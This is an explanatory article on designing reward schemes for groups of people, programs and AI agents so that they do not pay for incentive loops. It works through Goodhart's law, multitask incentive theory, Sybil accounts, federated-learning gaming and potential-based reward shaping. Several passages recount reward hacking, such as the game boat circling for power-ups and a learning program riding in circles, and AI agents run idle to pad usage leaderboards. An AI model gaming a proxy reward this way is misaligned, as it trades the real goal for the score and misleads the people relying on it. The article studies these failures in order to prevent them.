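# Rewarding useful work in groups of agents without creating incentive loops

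## What an incentive loop is and where it enters a reward scheme

A reward scheme is a set of rules by which a group rewards its members for contributing to a common purpose. Companies, open-source software projects, online forums and networks of programs that do jobs for one another all use such schemes. The reward may be money, points, a place in a ranking or a say in decisions. An incentive loop is a repeatable sequence of actions that earns a net reward under the rules without advancing the common purpose. An agent that finds one can keep collecting rewards until the budget runs out, which leaves less for the members who do useful work.

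A collective is a group of agents who work in a shared organization and whose actions jointly determine a result. The agents may be people, programs or AI systems. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) described the problem of rewarding such a group in general terms. They distinguish a "world utility", which rates how the whole system behaves over time, from the private utility that each agent pursues, and ask which private utilities produce a high world utility when the agents pursue them successfully. This is an inverse problem because the designer of a reward scheme starts from the result and works back to the rewards, whereas economists and ecologists mostly start from how the members behave and work out what the group will do. Wolpert and Tumer, who had software agents in mind, point out that a designer can choose what such agents want from scratch.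 Anyone who pays people has to design the payments around what those people already want.

### Five maintainers and 100 credits

Suppose five agents, A to E, maintain a shared software library, which is ready-made code that other programmers build into their own programs. The agents have 100 credits a week to divide among themselves. Their real goal is to save the library's users hours of work. An action is a useful contribution if users save more hours with it than they would have without it, so a fix that only duplicates one B has already finished does not count, however good it is.

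Hours saved can't be measured directly, because most users never report back and a change made in March may save most of its hours the following year. The scheme therefore rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for usefulness, such as closed tickets, lines of code, or favorable reviews. Gaming means raising one's reward through the proxy without making a matching useful contribution.

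Discussions of this problem usually start with two texts from 1975. One is an article by the management scholar Steven Kerr. In the updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) begins by observing that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. The other is a paper on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England. Central Banking quotes him as writing that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people put pressure on it "for control purposes." The popular wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) dispute Kerr's word "folly", arguing that organizations often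 have to serve two contradictory goals at once and that a reward that looks inconsistent may then be sensible.

### From the work to the payment and beyond

Any reward scheme turns a piece of work into a payment in stages. Say B rewrites the library's slow search function. The collective first measures the work, recording that one ticket was closed and search time fell by half. Then D judges the work by reading the change and deciding whether it does what B claims. Next, the collective divides the credit between B and C, because C had earlier found the slow part of the code and B's rewrite depended on that. The scheme then pays them, perhaps 8 credits to B and 4 to C. Finally, the payment may buy something, such as first pick of next week's tasks or a vote on how to spend the budget.

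A loop can enter anywhere along this route. A can inflate the ticket count, D can approve a friend's change without proper review, and C can claim a share of the credit for work that needed no help. In the last stage, what an agent has already earned affects what it can earn next. This stage is easy to overlook because it seems to lie outside the scheme.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, divide a reward scheme differently. They study federated learning, in which several organizations train one AI model together while each keeps its data to itself. They describe the platform's policy by how it evaluates, what it discloses to participants, how it rewards and how it audits. Disclosure matters because participants can aim only at scores they can see. In their model, a participant's payoff is the sum of reward minus cost over all rounds, with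 later rounds discounted. True welfare does not appear in that payoff, so it matters to a participant only as far as the metric tracks it.

Payment can take several forms, including reputation and tokens. Reputation is a score attached to an identity, built from its record, that others use to decide whom to trust, pay or give work. *DART* (2026), a framework for coordinating AI agents through a blockchain (a ledger that many parties keep jointly), uses a lasting record of each agent's reliability to help decide which agent gets a task. A token is a transferable unit that a system issues as payment, often tradable for money. Minting means creating new tokens rather than transferring existing ones. Some schemes also require a stake, a deposit that an agent loses if the others find that it has cheated.

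### The loop test

To find out whether a scheme pays for a loop, take a sequence of actions that leaves the library no better, add up the rewards and subtract the costs. If the sum is positive, the scheme pays for a loop. In symbols, let $V(s)$ be the hours that the library saves its users when it is in state $s$. Let $s_n$ be its state after the agent's $n$ actions, and $s_0$ the state it would have been in without them. Action $k$ brings the agent a reward $r_k$ and costs it $c_k$. The scheme pays for a loop if the agent can repeat a sequence for which

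$$V(s_n) \le V(s_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{n} (r_k - c_k) > 0.$$

Now suppose the library pays a flat bonus of 4 credits for each ticket closed, where a ticket is a recorded fault or request. A plants a small fault, opens a ticket for it, repairs the fault and closes the ticket. This takes effort worth 1 credit, so A gains 3 credits. If A does this twenty times in a week, A collects 80 of the 100 credits, a net gain of 60, and leaves the library unchanged. The remaining 20 credits pay for five real tickets among the other four agents. B's search function counts as one ticket, so if it took effort worth 12 credits, B loses 8.

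The test has to run over the whole sequence because single steps can look fine. A's repair, taken alone, is a useful contribution: the library was broken and now it works. A reviewer who saw only the repair would be right to approve it. (If the scheme charged 4 credits for causing the fault, A's sum would fall to −1.)

Costs include the risk of punishment. Suppose A has staked $S$ credits, and each round carries a chance $p$ that the others catch A and take the stake. If A keeps the bonus either way, the sum becomes $3 - pS$. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the stake must exceed 60 credits before the loop stops being profitable, which is a large stake for an agent that earns 20 in an ordinary week.

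The test counts only the agent's own costs, not the collective's. When others bear the cost of a loop, a very small reward is enough to make it worthwhile for the agent.

### Four forms of loop

#### Repeating an action

The planted fault belongs here, and so does a well-known case from a computer game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts how a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

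Employees at Meta and Amazon did something similar in 2026, when the proxy was how much staff used AI. The companies measured usage in tokens, here meaning the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, not tokens used as payment. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", that ranked some 85,000 colleagues by the number of tokens they used. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, puts the total at more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and The Decoder reported that some employees left AI agents running for hours to pad their numbers. Amazon's ranking was called Kirorank, and some workers set AI agents to pointless tasks to climb it, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

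Employees who padded their usage may have gained very little. Roytburg reports that Amazon had told employees usage would play no part in performance reviews, though several said they suspected managers were looking at it anyway. But the company paid for the computing, so running an idle agent cost the employee next to nothing, and a better place in the ranking could be reward enough. These accounts come from staff who spoke to reporters. They are decent evidence that padding happened, but they don't show how much of the 60 trillion it made up.

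Amazon withdrew Kirorank in May. In October it published a memo to its engineers, described in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In the memo, Amazon calls token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" as measures of productivity, but says such usage figures still "correlate well with the outputs that matter." These claims are consistent, because good engineers may well use the tools more, and the correlation can be real as long as nobody has a reason to fake usage, which is Goodhart's point.

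#### Exchanging credit

Suppose each maintainer can thank another for help, and every thank-you pays the recipient 2 credits from the weekly budget. C and D can thank each other without having helped, gain 2 credits each for a minute's typing, and do it again the next day. This is collusion, which means agents coordinating to raise their joint reward at the expense of the goal. The record would look the same if they had helped each other. The loop depends on the credits coming from outside the pair. If C and D had to pay for thanks from their own balances, they would only pass the same 2 credits back and forth.

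#### Multiplying identities

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one agent uses to pose as several agents. If the library splits its 100 weekly credits equally among its five registered maintainers, each gets 20. If C then registers five more accounts, it holds six of the ten and collects 60 credits, while each of the other maintainers drops to 10.

Accounts can be very cheap to make. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had more than 1.6 million registered agents within about a week, but Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or roughly 94 agents per owner. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that one of those researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. An owner who openly runs several agents is not cheating anybody. The accounts become Sybil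 identities when one owner passes them off as independent parties, and this creates an incentive loop when it brings in votes or payments worth more than the accounts cost.

#### Using reward to gain more reward

Suppose credits can buy votes on next week's budget, and every 10 credits D spends on votes bring D 15 credits the week after. D gains 5 credits without benefiting the library. A earns 3 credits per ticket no matter how many A has closed before, but D's income grows with the credits D already holds. D's 10 credits become 15, then 22.5, and at that rate would exceed the entire budget of 100 in the sixth week.

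Reputation can work the same way without any purchase. In a system such as *DART*, a good record helps an agent get tasks, and completing tasks can improve its record. Much of this is intended, since records are kept in order to give work to reliable agents. It becomes a loop when the score brings in rewards without useful work. This often starts with reputation farming, in which an agent acts to raise its score and not for the usefulness the score should record.

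The forms also combine. C's six accounts could thank one another every day and spend the proceeds on votes.

### What does not count as a loop

Suppose agent E forges a test report and collects 15 credits for a change that does not work. This is both gaming and cheating, but the damage stops at 15 credits unless E can do it again. A loop that nets 3 credits a round nets $3n$ after $n$ rounds, so a small loop can end up costing more than a large fraud. A loop also need not break any rule. For example, agent A could open a ticket asking for tabs in place of spaces, close it, and then open another asking for the reverse. Punishment works against E because E lied, but to stop A the collective has to change what it pays for, or write a rule against such tickets before it can punish A.

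Honest work on a slightly wrong target is harder to tell apart from an incentive loop. B notices that all tickets earn the same reward and starts picking the easy ones. The tickets are real and users do save time, but less than if B had taken the hard ones. This fits a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy and a true goal "hackable" if they rank two courses of action in opposite order. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot scores better by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

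Hackability is too common, though, to be much use as a warning sign. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal, or if either the proxy or the goal is constant, meaning that its value is the same whatever the agent does. A scheme whose payments depend on what the agent does would therefore need a proxy that agrees with the real goal on every comparison, and a count of closed tickets does not. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests that a definition of reward hacking (the machine-learning term for gaming) should set a threshold for the true reward, so that a result below it counts as hacking and a merely imperfect result above it does not. The loop test already has such a threshold, which is the hours the library would have saved if the agent had done nothing.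 B's easy tickets are above it and are a reason to adjust the price of hard tickets at some point, whereas A's planted faults can use up most of the budget by the end of the week.

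## Choosing what to pay for

Paying more for hard tickets works only if the collective can tell which tickets are hard. Much of the work on the library also isn't recorded in any number. B reviews other people's changes, D answers newcomers' questions and E keeps the documentation readable. None of this closes a ticket, so a bonus for closing tickets gives all three a reason to do less of it.

### One measured task, one unmeasured

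Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how large a performance bonus should be. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but measure curiosity and clear writing badly, so teachers may neglect curiosity and writing to spend more time on basic skills.

In the library's terms, suppose an agent closes $t_1$ tickets and spends $t_2$ hours on review. This brings the users a value $B(t_1, t_2)$ and costs the agent $C(t_1, t_2)$ in effort. The collective can't observe review. It sees only a ticket count $x = t_1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error, and it pays a wage $w = \alpha x + \beta$, with $\alpha$ the bonus per ticket and $\beta$ a fixed amount. The agent keeps closing tickets until one more would cost it $\alpha$ in effort. It does some review as well,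 because most people will do a certain amount of useful work without a bonus, but only up to the point where another hour becomes a burden. As long as the agent does some of both, the best bonus is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

Here $B_1$ is the value of one more ticket and $B_2$ the value of one more hour of review. The double subscripts on $C$ describe how the burden of each task grows as the agent does more of either one. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the number of hours of review the agent drops for each extra ticket, so the numerator is the value of a ticket minus the value of the review the library loses. In the denominator, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in the count and $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk. A noisy count makes pay uncertain, and the collective has to compensate the agent for that, so more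 noise means a smaller bonus.

Suppose a real ticket is worth 4 credits to the users, the same as the flat bonus. Each extra ticket takes half an hour of review, and an hour of review is worth 6 credits. The library gains $4 - 3 = 1$ credit per extra ticket, so with an exact count the best bonus is 1. At a bonus of 4, the agent goes on closing tickets that require up to 4 credits' worth of effort and bring the library 1. With some noise in the count ($r\sigma^2 = 1$, $C_{11} = C_{22} = 1$ and $C_{12} = 0.5$), the best bonus drops to $1/1.75$, or about 0.57. If the count is exact but an hour of review is worth 8 credits, the best bonus is zero, and at 10 credits the formula gives $-1$, a charge for closing tickets. A charge would achieve little if agents could stop reporting the tickets they close. In that case, as Holmstrom and Milgrom note, the best bonus may be zero even when the measure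 is perfectly accurate.

The smaller bonus also removes A's incentive to plant faults, because planting and repairing one takes effort worth 1 credit, the same as the bonus.

The best bonus is higher when the two tasks help each other. If repairing a piece of code makes it easier to review changes to the same piece, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus rises above 4, again assuming an exact count. The worst case is an agent that cares only about its total hours, not how they are split between the tasks. Any positive bonus, however small, then moves all of its effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if, in this case, the result is also worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They give the example of a homeowner who doesn't pay a builder extra for finishing on time, because the builder would save time by taking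 less care.

This result depends on the assumption that agents will do some work for a fixed wage. That assumption fits salaried staff and volunteers better than it fits a program written to maximize its payments.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer some evidence from fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales and, because they owned their business, lost money if they ran it down. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. This fits the theory, but franchisees and salaried managers may differ in other ways. In a review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) predicts that complex jobs will generally not have explicit performance pay.

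### What makes a measure worth paying for

The collective can often choose between several measures, none of which is the goal itself. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay tied to such a measure generally falls short of the ideal, even for an agent that doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how closely the measure's response to effort matches the goal's. A good measure responds most to effort in the situations where effort does the most good.

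A small example makes the condition concrete. Suppose half of the tickets that reach B are real faults, where a unit of effort adds 4 credits of value and 1 point to B's score. The other half are trivial requests, where a unit of effort adds no value and 3 points. B can tell them apart and the collective can't. Let $v$ be what a unit of effort adds to the value and $p$ what it adds to the score, and let $a$ units of effort cost B $a^2/2$ credits. The best bonus per point is then

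$$b = \frac{E[vp]}{E[p^2]} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.4,$$

where $E$ stands for the average over the two kinds of ticket. After subtracting the cost of effort, the scheme yields 0.4 credits per ticket. A score that ignored trivial requests would support a bonus of 4 and yield 4 credits per ticket, ten times as much.

A measure can fail this condition and still look good in past records, as Amazon's usage figures may. Baker cares about how much output one engineer adds by raising the figure.

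### Thresholds and prizes

A scheme can also pay a bonus all at once, when an agent reaches a target. If the library pays 40 credits for the tenth ticket in a month, an agent with nine tickets gains 40 credits from one more. An agent with three tickets on the 30th gains nothing from one more, and neither does an agent who already has ten. Agents are therefore most tempted to fake a ticket when they are just short of the target.

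Badges on websites work like this, though the reward is only a mark on a profile. In the best-known study of badges, *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013), Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues modeled how users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, respond to a badge for a set number of actions. They found that users did more of the rewarded action, such as voting on posts, as they neared the required number, and called this effect steering.

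Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, fitted a different model to data from thousands of Stack Overflow users and concluded that steering is less widespread than people had thought. Only about a fifth of users seemed to respond to badges. Part of the apparent effect can come from how researchers align the data. Users reach a badge's threshold on a day when they are active, so aligning many users by that day makes average activity peak there, even if none of them had heard of the badge. A fifth of users can still do a lot of damage if faking is easy, as a T-shirt promotion showed the same year.

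DigitalOcean, a cloud-hosting company, runs an annual event called Hacktoberfest to encourage work on open-source software. In 2020 it promised a T-shirt, or a tree planted in the participant's name, to the first 70,000 people who submitted four pull requests in October. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers have to read and accept or reject. Under the original rules, a request counted unless a maintainer marked it invalid or spam. Participants flooded projects with requests that changed a word or two, or added a phrase such as "amazing project" to a description. Domenic Denicola, a maintainer of the HTML standard, wrote as the event opened that he and his colleagues had already closed 11 spam requests in one repository that day.

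Each participant could win only one shirt, so they had little reason to make more than four requests. But a shirt was worth a few minutes of typing, and there were 70,000 to win. Maintainers had to deal with the resulting spam.

Within days, DigitalOcean changed the rules to reward accepted requests instead of submitted ones. A request counted only if the project had opted in and a maintainer had merged, approved or otherwise accepted it. Maintainers who wanted no part in the event no longer had to police it. Someone could still set up a project and approve their own four requests, but that wouldn't waste anyone else's time. In 2023, the organizers gave out digital badges instead of shirts.

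### Weaker rewards and more measures

The simplest remedy is to pay less per unit, as the multitask model recommends. But agents will then put in less effort, and the library will get fewer tickets closed, including real ones that users are waiting for. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can avoid some of this loss by dividing the work differently. One agent takes the tasks that are easy to measure and earns a strong bonus, and another takes the rest for something closer to a fixed wage. If A only closes tickets and D only reviews, a ticket bonus can't draw A away from reviewing. However, the strong bonus makes planted faults profitable again, so this division works best where the count is hard to fake.

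A second option is to pay for more than one thing. The library could add reviewers' ratings to the ticket count and subtract points for faults that reappear within a month. Using more measures rewards more of the work, but each one takes time to collect, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Work that still isn't measured also becomes less attractive by comparison.

Judgment can fill part of that gap. A supervisor who knows the work can reward review work that counts miss, but the agent has to trust that the bonus will come, since nobody can prove to an outsider that it was earned. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) find that, in some circumstances, better objective measures make the working relationship more valuable to the firm, so it has less reason to break its promise and can put more weight on judgment.

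### Hidden and random tests

Suppose D needs a full day each week to measure either ticket work or review, so the collective can have only one of them measured. If everyone knows on Monday which task D will measure, they will work only on that one. If D chooses at random on Friday, an agent that neglects either task risks lower pay. But everyone's pay then depends partly on luck, and agents that dislike this will want a higher fixed wage.

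Kim and colleagues study a related choice in federated learning, where the platform can score participants partly on public tests and partly on hidden ones. They prove that moving weight to the hidden tests never increases their index of manipulability, which is roughly the most that one participant can raise the score per unit of real improvement. The proof assumes that participants can influence the hidden tests only through real improvement, and whether that is true is the main thing a platform would want to know. Low values of the index are also hard to interpret, because it reaches zero only if no participant can raise the score at all, even by doing better work.

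Their second quantity, the Price of Gaming, is easier to use:

$$\text{PoG} = \frac{W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{gaming}}}{W_{\text{aligned}}},$$

the share of true welfare lost when participants can game the score, compared with a platform where nobody does.

In a simulation with 30 percent gamers, welfare fell from 0.952 to 0.325, a 66 percent loss, and the score fell from 0.952 to 0.358. Kim and colleagues regard this as a platform that still looks healthy on the surface, but an operator who remembered the earlier score would surely ask why it had dropped. Making penalties five times as strong reduced the welfare loss only from 67 to 64 percent. Shifting weight to hidden tests made the score track welfare more closely, but welfare fell slightly. When the weight on public tests went from 100 to 20 percent, the gap between score and welfare shrank from 0.058 to 0.011, while welfare fell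 from 0.341 to 0.309 and participation from 67 to 60 percent.

Kim and colleagues also trained real models on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. Thirty participants trained a model together, and the public score covered only five of the categories. As before, 30 percent of the participants gamed the score, this time by discarding their data on the other five categories, which stood for the true goal. Accuracy on the public categories rose from 86.8 to 97.2 percent, while accuracy on the others fell from 89.8 to 86.2 percent, a relative drop of 4 percent. Overall accuracy rose by about one point, so the result is a loss only if one accepts that the five unscored categories are what matters.

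A further test included the neglected categories in the public score. With 60 percent of the weight on those categories, gaming lowered accuracy by 2.9 points instead of 5.2. But about half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy in the comparison runs without gamers. There was no obvious reason for accuracy to fall in those runs, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

In all these experiments, the researchers decide in advance which agents game the rules and how. The results can show how much harm gaming does, but not whether a different rule would lead any agent to stop, which is what a designer most needs to know. The main experiments also don't test the claim about how strong penalties should be. Kim and colleagues define a minimum penalty that deters harmful gaming and a maximum beyond which penalties also discourage useful cooperation, and they state that the minimum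 never exceeds the maximum. But their proof allows for cases where no penalty meets both conditions, which it would have to rule out to support that claim. A platform may well face such a case if its audits can't tell collusion from cooperation.

### Paying once the value is visible

The collective can decide what a change is worth after users have had it for a year, rather than guess in advance. This is called retroactive funding, and it comes close to applying the loop test to the whole sequence of actions. If A plants a fault and repairs it during the year, a voter who compares the library at the start and end of the year will find no improvement from the repair to pay for.

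The best-known example of paying for work after it is done is Optimism, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply. Since 2021 it has held funding rounds for existing work, such as developer tools and teaching material. In the third round, which ended in January 2024, a selected group of voters divided 30 million of Optimism's OP tokens among 501 of the more than 600 projects that had applied. A project needed votes from at least 17 voters to receive anything, and its award depended on the median amount they proposed.

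These rules limited what the voters could reward. Nobody could study all of the more than 600 applications, and a useful tool that only 16 voters recognized received nothing. The ballots therefore measured a mix of usefulness and fame, which are hard to separate because a project that many people use will usually be famous too. Using the median does stop one enthusiastic friend from raising an award very far.

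In the fourth round, Optimism asked voters to choose and weight measures of impact, such as numbers of transactions and active users, then calculated awards from them. Voters no longer had to read hundreds of applications, but the change brought back proxies, which give a project that expects another round a reason to generate transactions just to raise its count. Optimism tried to limit this with measures that counted only users it considered trustworthy. Waiting to judge work helps against gaming only if the judges assess the value that has appeared by then, because agents can use the year to inflate a count.

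Another drawback of retroactive payment is that contributors have to support themselves until the money comes, and it may never come. B may be able to wait a year for 12 credits, while C, who has no savings, takes paid work elsewhere.

### Payment and the willingness to help

All four options assume that paying more for a task gets more of it done. But many people work on shared projects for free, and paying them may weaken their original motivation. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent 180 Israeli high-school students door to door in pairs to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1 percent of what they collected, paid from the researchers' money rather than the donations, collected about 154, and pairs promised 10 percent collected about 219.

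This result complicates the advice to keep bonuses small. In the multitask model, a small bonus is a compromise between a large one and none, but in this experiment it did worse than either. If a collective of volunteers calculates that its best bonus is half a credit, it might do better to pay a fixed amount or nothing.

Wittek (2022), in *Reputation Traps*, offers a broader sociological explanation of how such a decline can feed on itself. He argues that cooperation depends on members' willingness to contribute, which lasts only while the group's norms are at the front of their minds. Following a norm always takes some sacrifice, so compliance fades unless the organization supports it. Bonuses and targets are designed for people who pursue their own gain, and do nothing to keep the norm in mind. Members then contribute less, and cooperation can keep shrinking. Wittek expects similar traps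 from arrangements that rely on reputation, greater autonomy or group identity, so replacing credits with a reputation score would not avoid the problem. The essay draws on earlier studies, and it explains the decline more than it tests how often it happens.

Blood donation, an old example in this debate, offers evidence on the other side. In a field experiment with the American Red Cross, published in 2014, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 to give blood. The offers made people more likely to donate, and larger cards worked better. They found no long-term effect, so the rewards did not put donors off giving later. But some of the extra donors had only moved from other blood drives nearby. A collective that pays for one kind of help should check whether the new helpers have just stopped helping somewhere else.

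## Rewarding progress without paying for repetition

Contributors who can't wait a year for an award need some payment along the way. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In this method, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favor the actions that earn more. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the program may never reach it by chance, and then it learns nothing. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

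In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to steer a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first, they rewarded the program for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, because part of every circle led toward the goal and so every lap earned a reward.

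The loop is easiest to see on a straight road where each step loses the rider 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal, a step forward earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a rider who goes forward and back gains 1 point every two steps. If future points count as much as present ones, riding back and forth forever earns more than any prize for reaching the goal. The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 points for each step back. The same two steps then earn 2 and −4 points, a net loss of 2, which is the same as without the added rewards and penalties.

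### Paying for differences

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives each state $s$ of the work a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher the closer the work is to done. When an action moves the work from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

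$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a credit arriving one step from now is worth today. The idea predates the 1999 paper, and the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace it to a 1975 article by Porteus.

To see what the payments add up to, suppose an agent's $n$ actions take the work from $s_0$ through $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on to $s_n$. Each payment counts for $\gamma$ times as much as it would have one step earlier, so the total is

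$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})].$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The second bracket also contributes $+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, which the third cancels, and so on down the line. Only the two ends are left:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k F(s_k, s_{k+1}) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

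In the library, let an open ticket have a potential of 0 and a closed one a potential of 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Closing the ticket pays $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ credits. Reopening it pays $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$, but one step later, when 10 credits are worth 9 of today's. If A closes and reopens the same ticket, the discounted total is zero. A flat bonus of 10 credits per closure pays A again each time:

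| Step | A's action | Flat bonus | Potential-based payment | Its value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closes | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | reopens | 0 | −10 | −9 |
| 2 | closes | 10 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 3 | reopens | 0 | −10 | −7.29 |

After four steps, A has earned 18.1 discounted credits from the flat bonus, and the total approaches 52.6 if A never stops. A has earned nothing from the potential-based payments and has spent effort on all four steps.

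Closing the ticket still earns A 9 credits every time, even the hundredth, so that step of the loop stays profitable. But reopening it takes 10 credits from A, as if A were repaying a 9-credit loan with one credit of interest for one step.

The total also depends on how long the agent takes. Suppose the ticket starts out closed, and A reopens it and closes it again. A loses 10 credits and then receives 9, worth 8.1 after discounting, for a total of −1.9. A would have lost the same amount by leaving the ticket closed for those two steps, so the loss isn't a penalty for reopening it. Each step that the ticket stays closed changes A's credits by $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$, and two such steps total −1.9 after discounting. Any two paths with the same starting state, ending state and number of steps give the same total, so a detour or a loop can't raise it.

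### What the guarantee requires

Call a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state a policy, and let $J_\pi(s)$ be the discounted total of ordinary rewards that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. If the work goes on indefinitely, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks toward zero, and the expected total including the extra payments is

$$J'_\pi(s) = J_\pi(s) - \Phi(s).$$

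The amount subtracted depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so every policy loses the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, and a loop that gained the agent nothing under the ordinary rewards still gains it nothing. Klassen (2016) points out in course slides that the equation holds for every policy, so policies that were nearly the best also remain so.

The term shrinks only if the potential is bounded, meaning it can't exceed some fixed limit. If A could double a ticket's potential at every step, say by adding comments to the ticket, the term would grow by a factor of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ per step.

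When a task can end, the potential of its final state must be zero. Suppose the library pays an ordinary reward of 12 credits when B's fix goes into a release, which completes the task. B still gets 9 credits for closing the ticket, as an advance on that reward. At the release, B receives 12 credits and gives back 10, for a net of 2. After discounting, B earns $9 + 0.9 \times 2 = 10.8$ credits, the same as 12 credits paid at the release would have been worth without shaping.

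The scheme fails if an agent can leave without repaying the advance. If preparing the release takes effort worth 3 credits, B earns 8.1 by staying to finish and 9 by closing the ticket and leaving. Contributors to an open-source project can leave with the advance, unlike programs in a simulation. The collective could hold back part of the advance or ask for a deposit, though either would make the advance less useful to someone who needs the money now.

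Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the proof also assumes that the work is certain to reach its final state eventually, whatever the agent does. Otherwise the ordinary rewards might not add up to a finite total.

Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential-based form is necessary in the limited sense that any other extra payment will mislead agents in some task, though not in every task. Suppose B can rewrite a function directly or write a draft first, and the library pays 2 credits more in bonuses for the route through the draft. No potential could produce this gap if both routes took equally long, because both begin and end in the same state. The bonus leads B to choose the worse route if the direct route is really better by 1 credit, but does no harm if it is better by 5. A designer who knows the task well can therefore safely use other kinds of payment.

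### Choosing the potential

In principle, the best choice is to set $\Phi(s)$ equal to the total reward that the best policy would earn from state $s$. An action that follows the best policy then nets zero on average and any worse action nets less, so an agent can identify the best action by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew these totals would already have solved the task, so in practice the designer has to estimate them.

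Klassen describes a test problem from the 1999 paper in which an agent has to cross a square grid from corner to corner. The agent loses 1 point per step. A move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, so getting one square closer takes about $1/0.8 = 1.25$ steps. The potential is $-1.25$ times the distance to the goal. In a harder version, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order on the way, and each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole trip. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can shorten learning substantially.

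The flags resemble milestones in a long rewrite of the library. Unlike an ordinary milestone bonus, the reward under this rule is taken back from B if later work undoes the milestone. A poor estimate of the milestones' value can slow learning by misdirecting the agent at first, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Learned and changing potentials

That tolerance for error makes it tempting to have a machine do the estimating. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) did this for simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They had a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text, choose which of two pictures showed more progress. They then trained a second model on these choices and used its output as the potential. They capped the potential at 0.9, below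 the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so that reaching the goal would still bring a positive net reward after the potential was subtracted at the end.

The choices were often wrong. On the button task they were right 59 percent of the time, yet learning was faster than with a reward designed by hand. To test how much error the method could tolerate, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy and ran each setting 20 times on a door-opening task. Even when every label was wrong, the robot eventually learned to open the door, though it did worse at first than with no extra rewards. In a separate comparison, they added the output of a similar model directly to the reward, without taking differences. This interfered with learning on three of five tasks.

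These results support the theory, but they don't show that the speedup always came from the model's knowledge. In the door test, all the shaped runs, even those with wholly wrong labels, eventually did better than the runs without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the extra rewards may simply have made the robot explore more. That could also explain part of the gains elsewhere.

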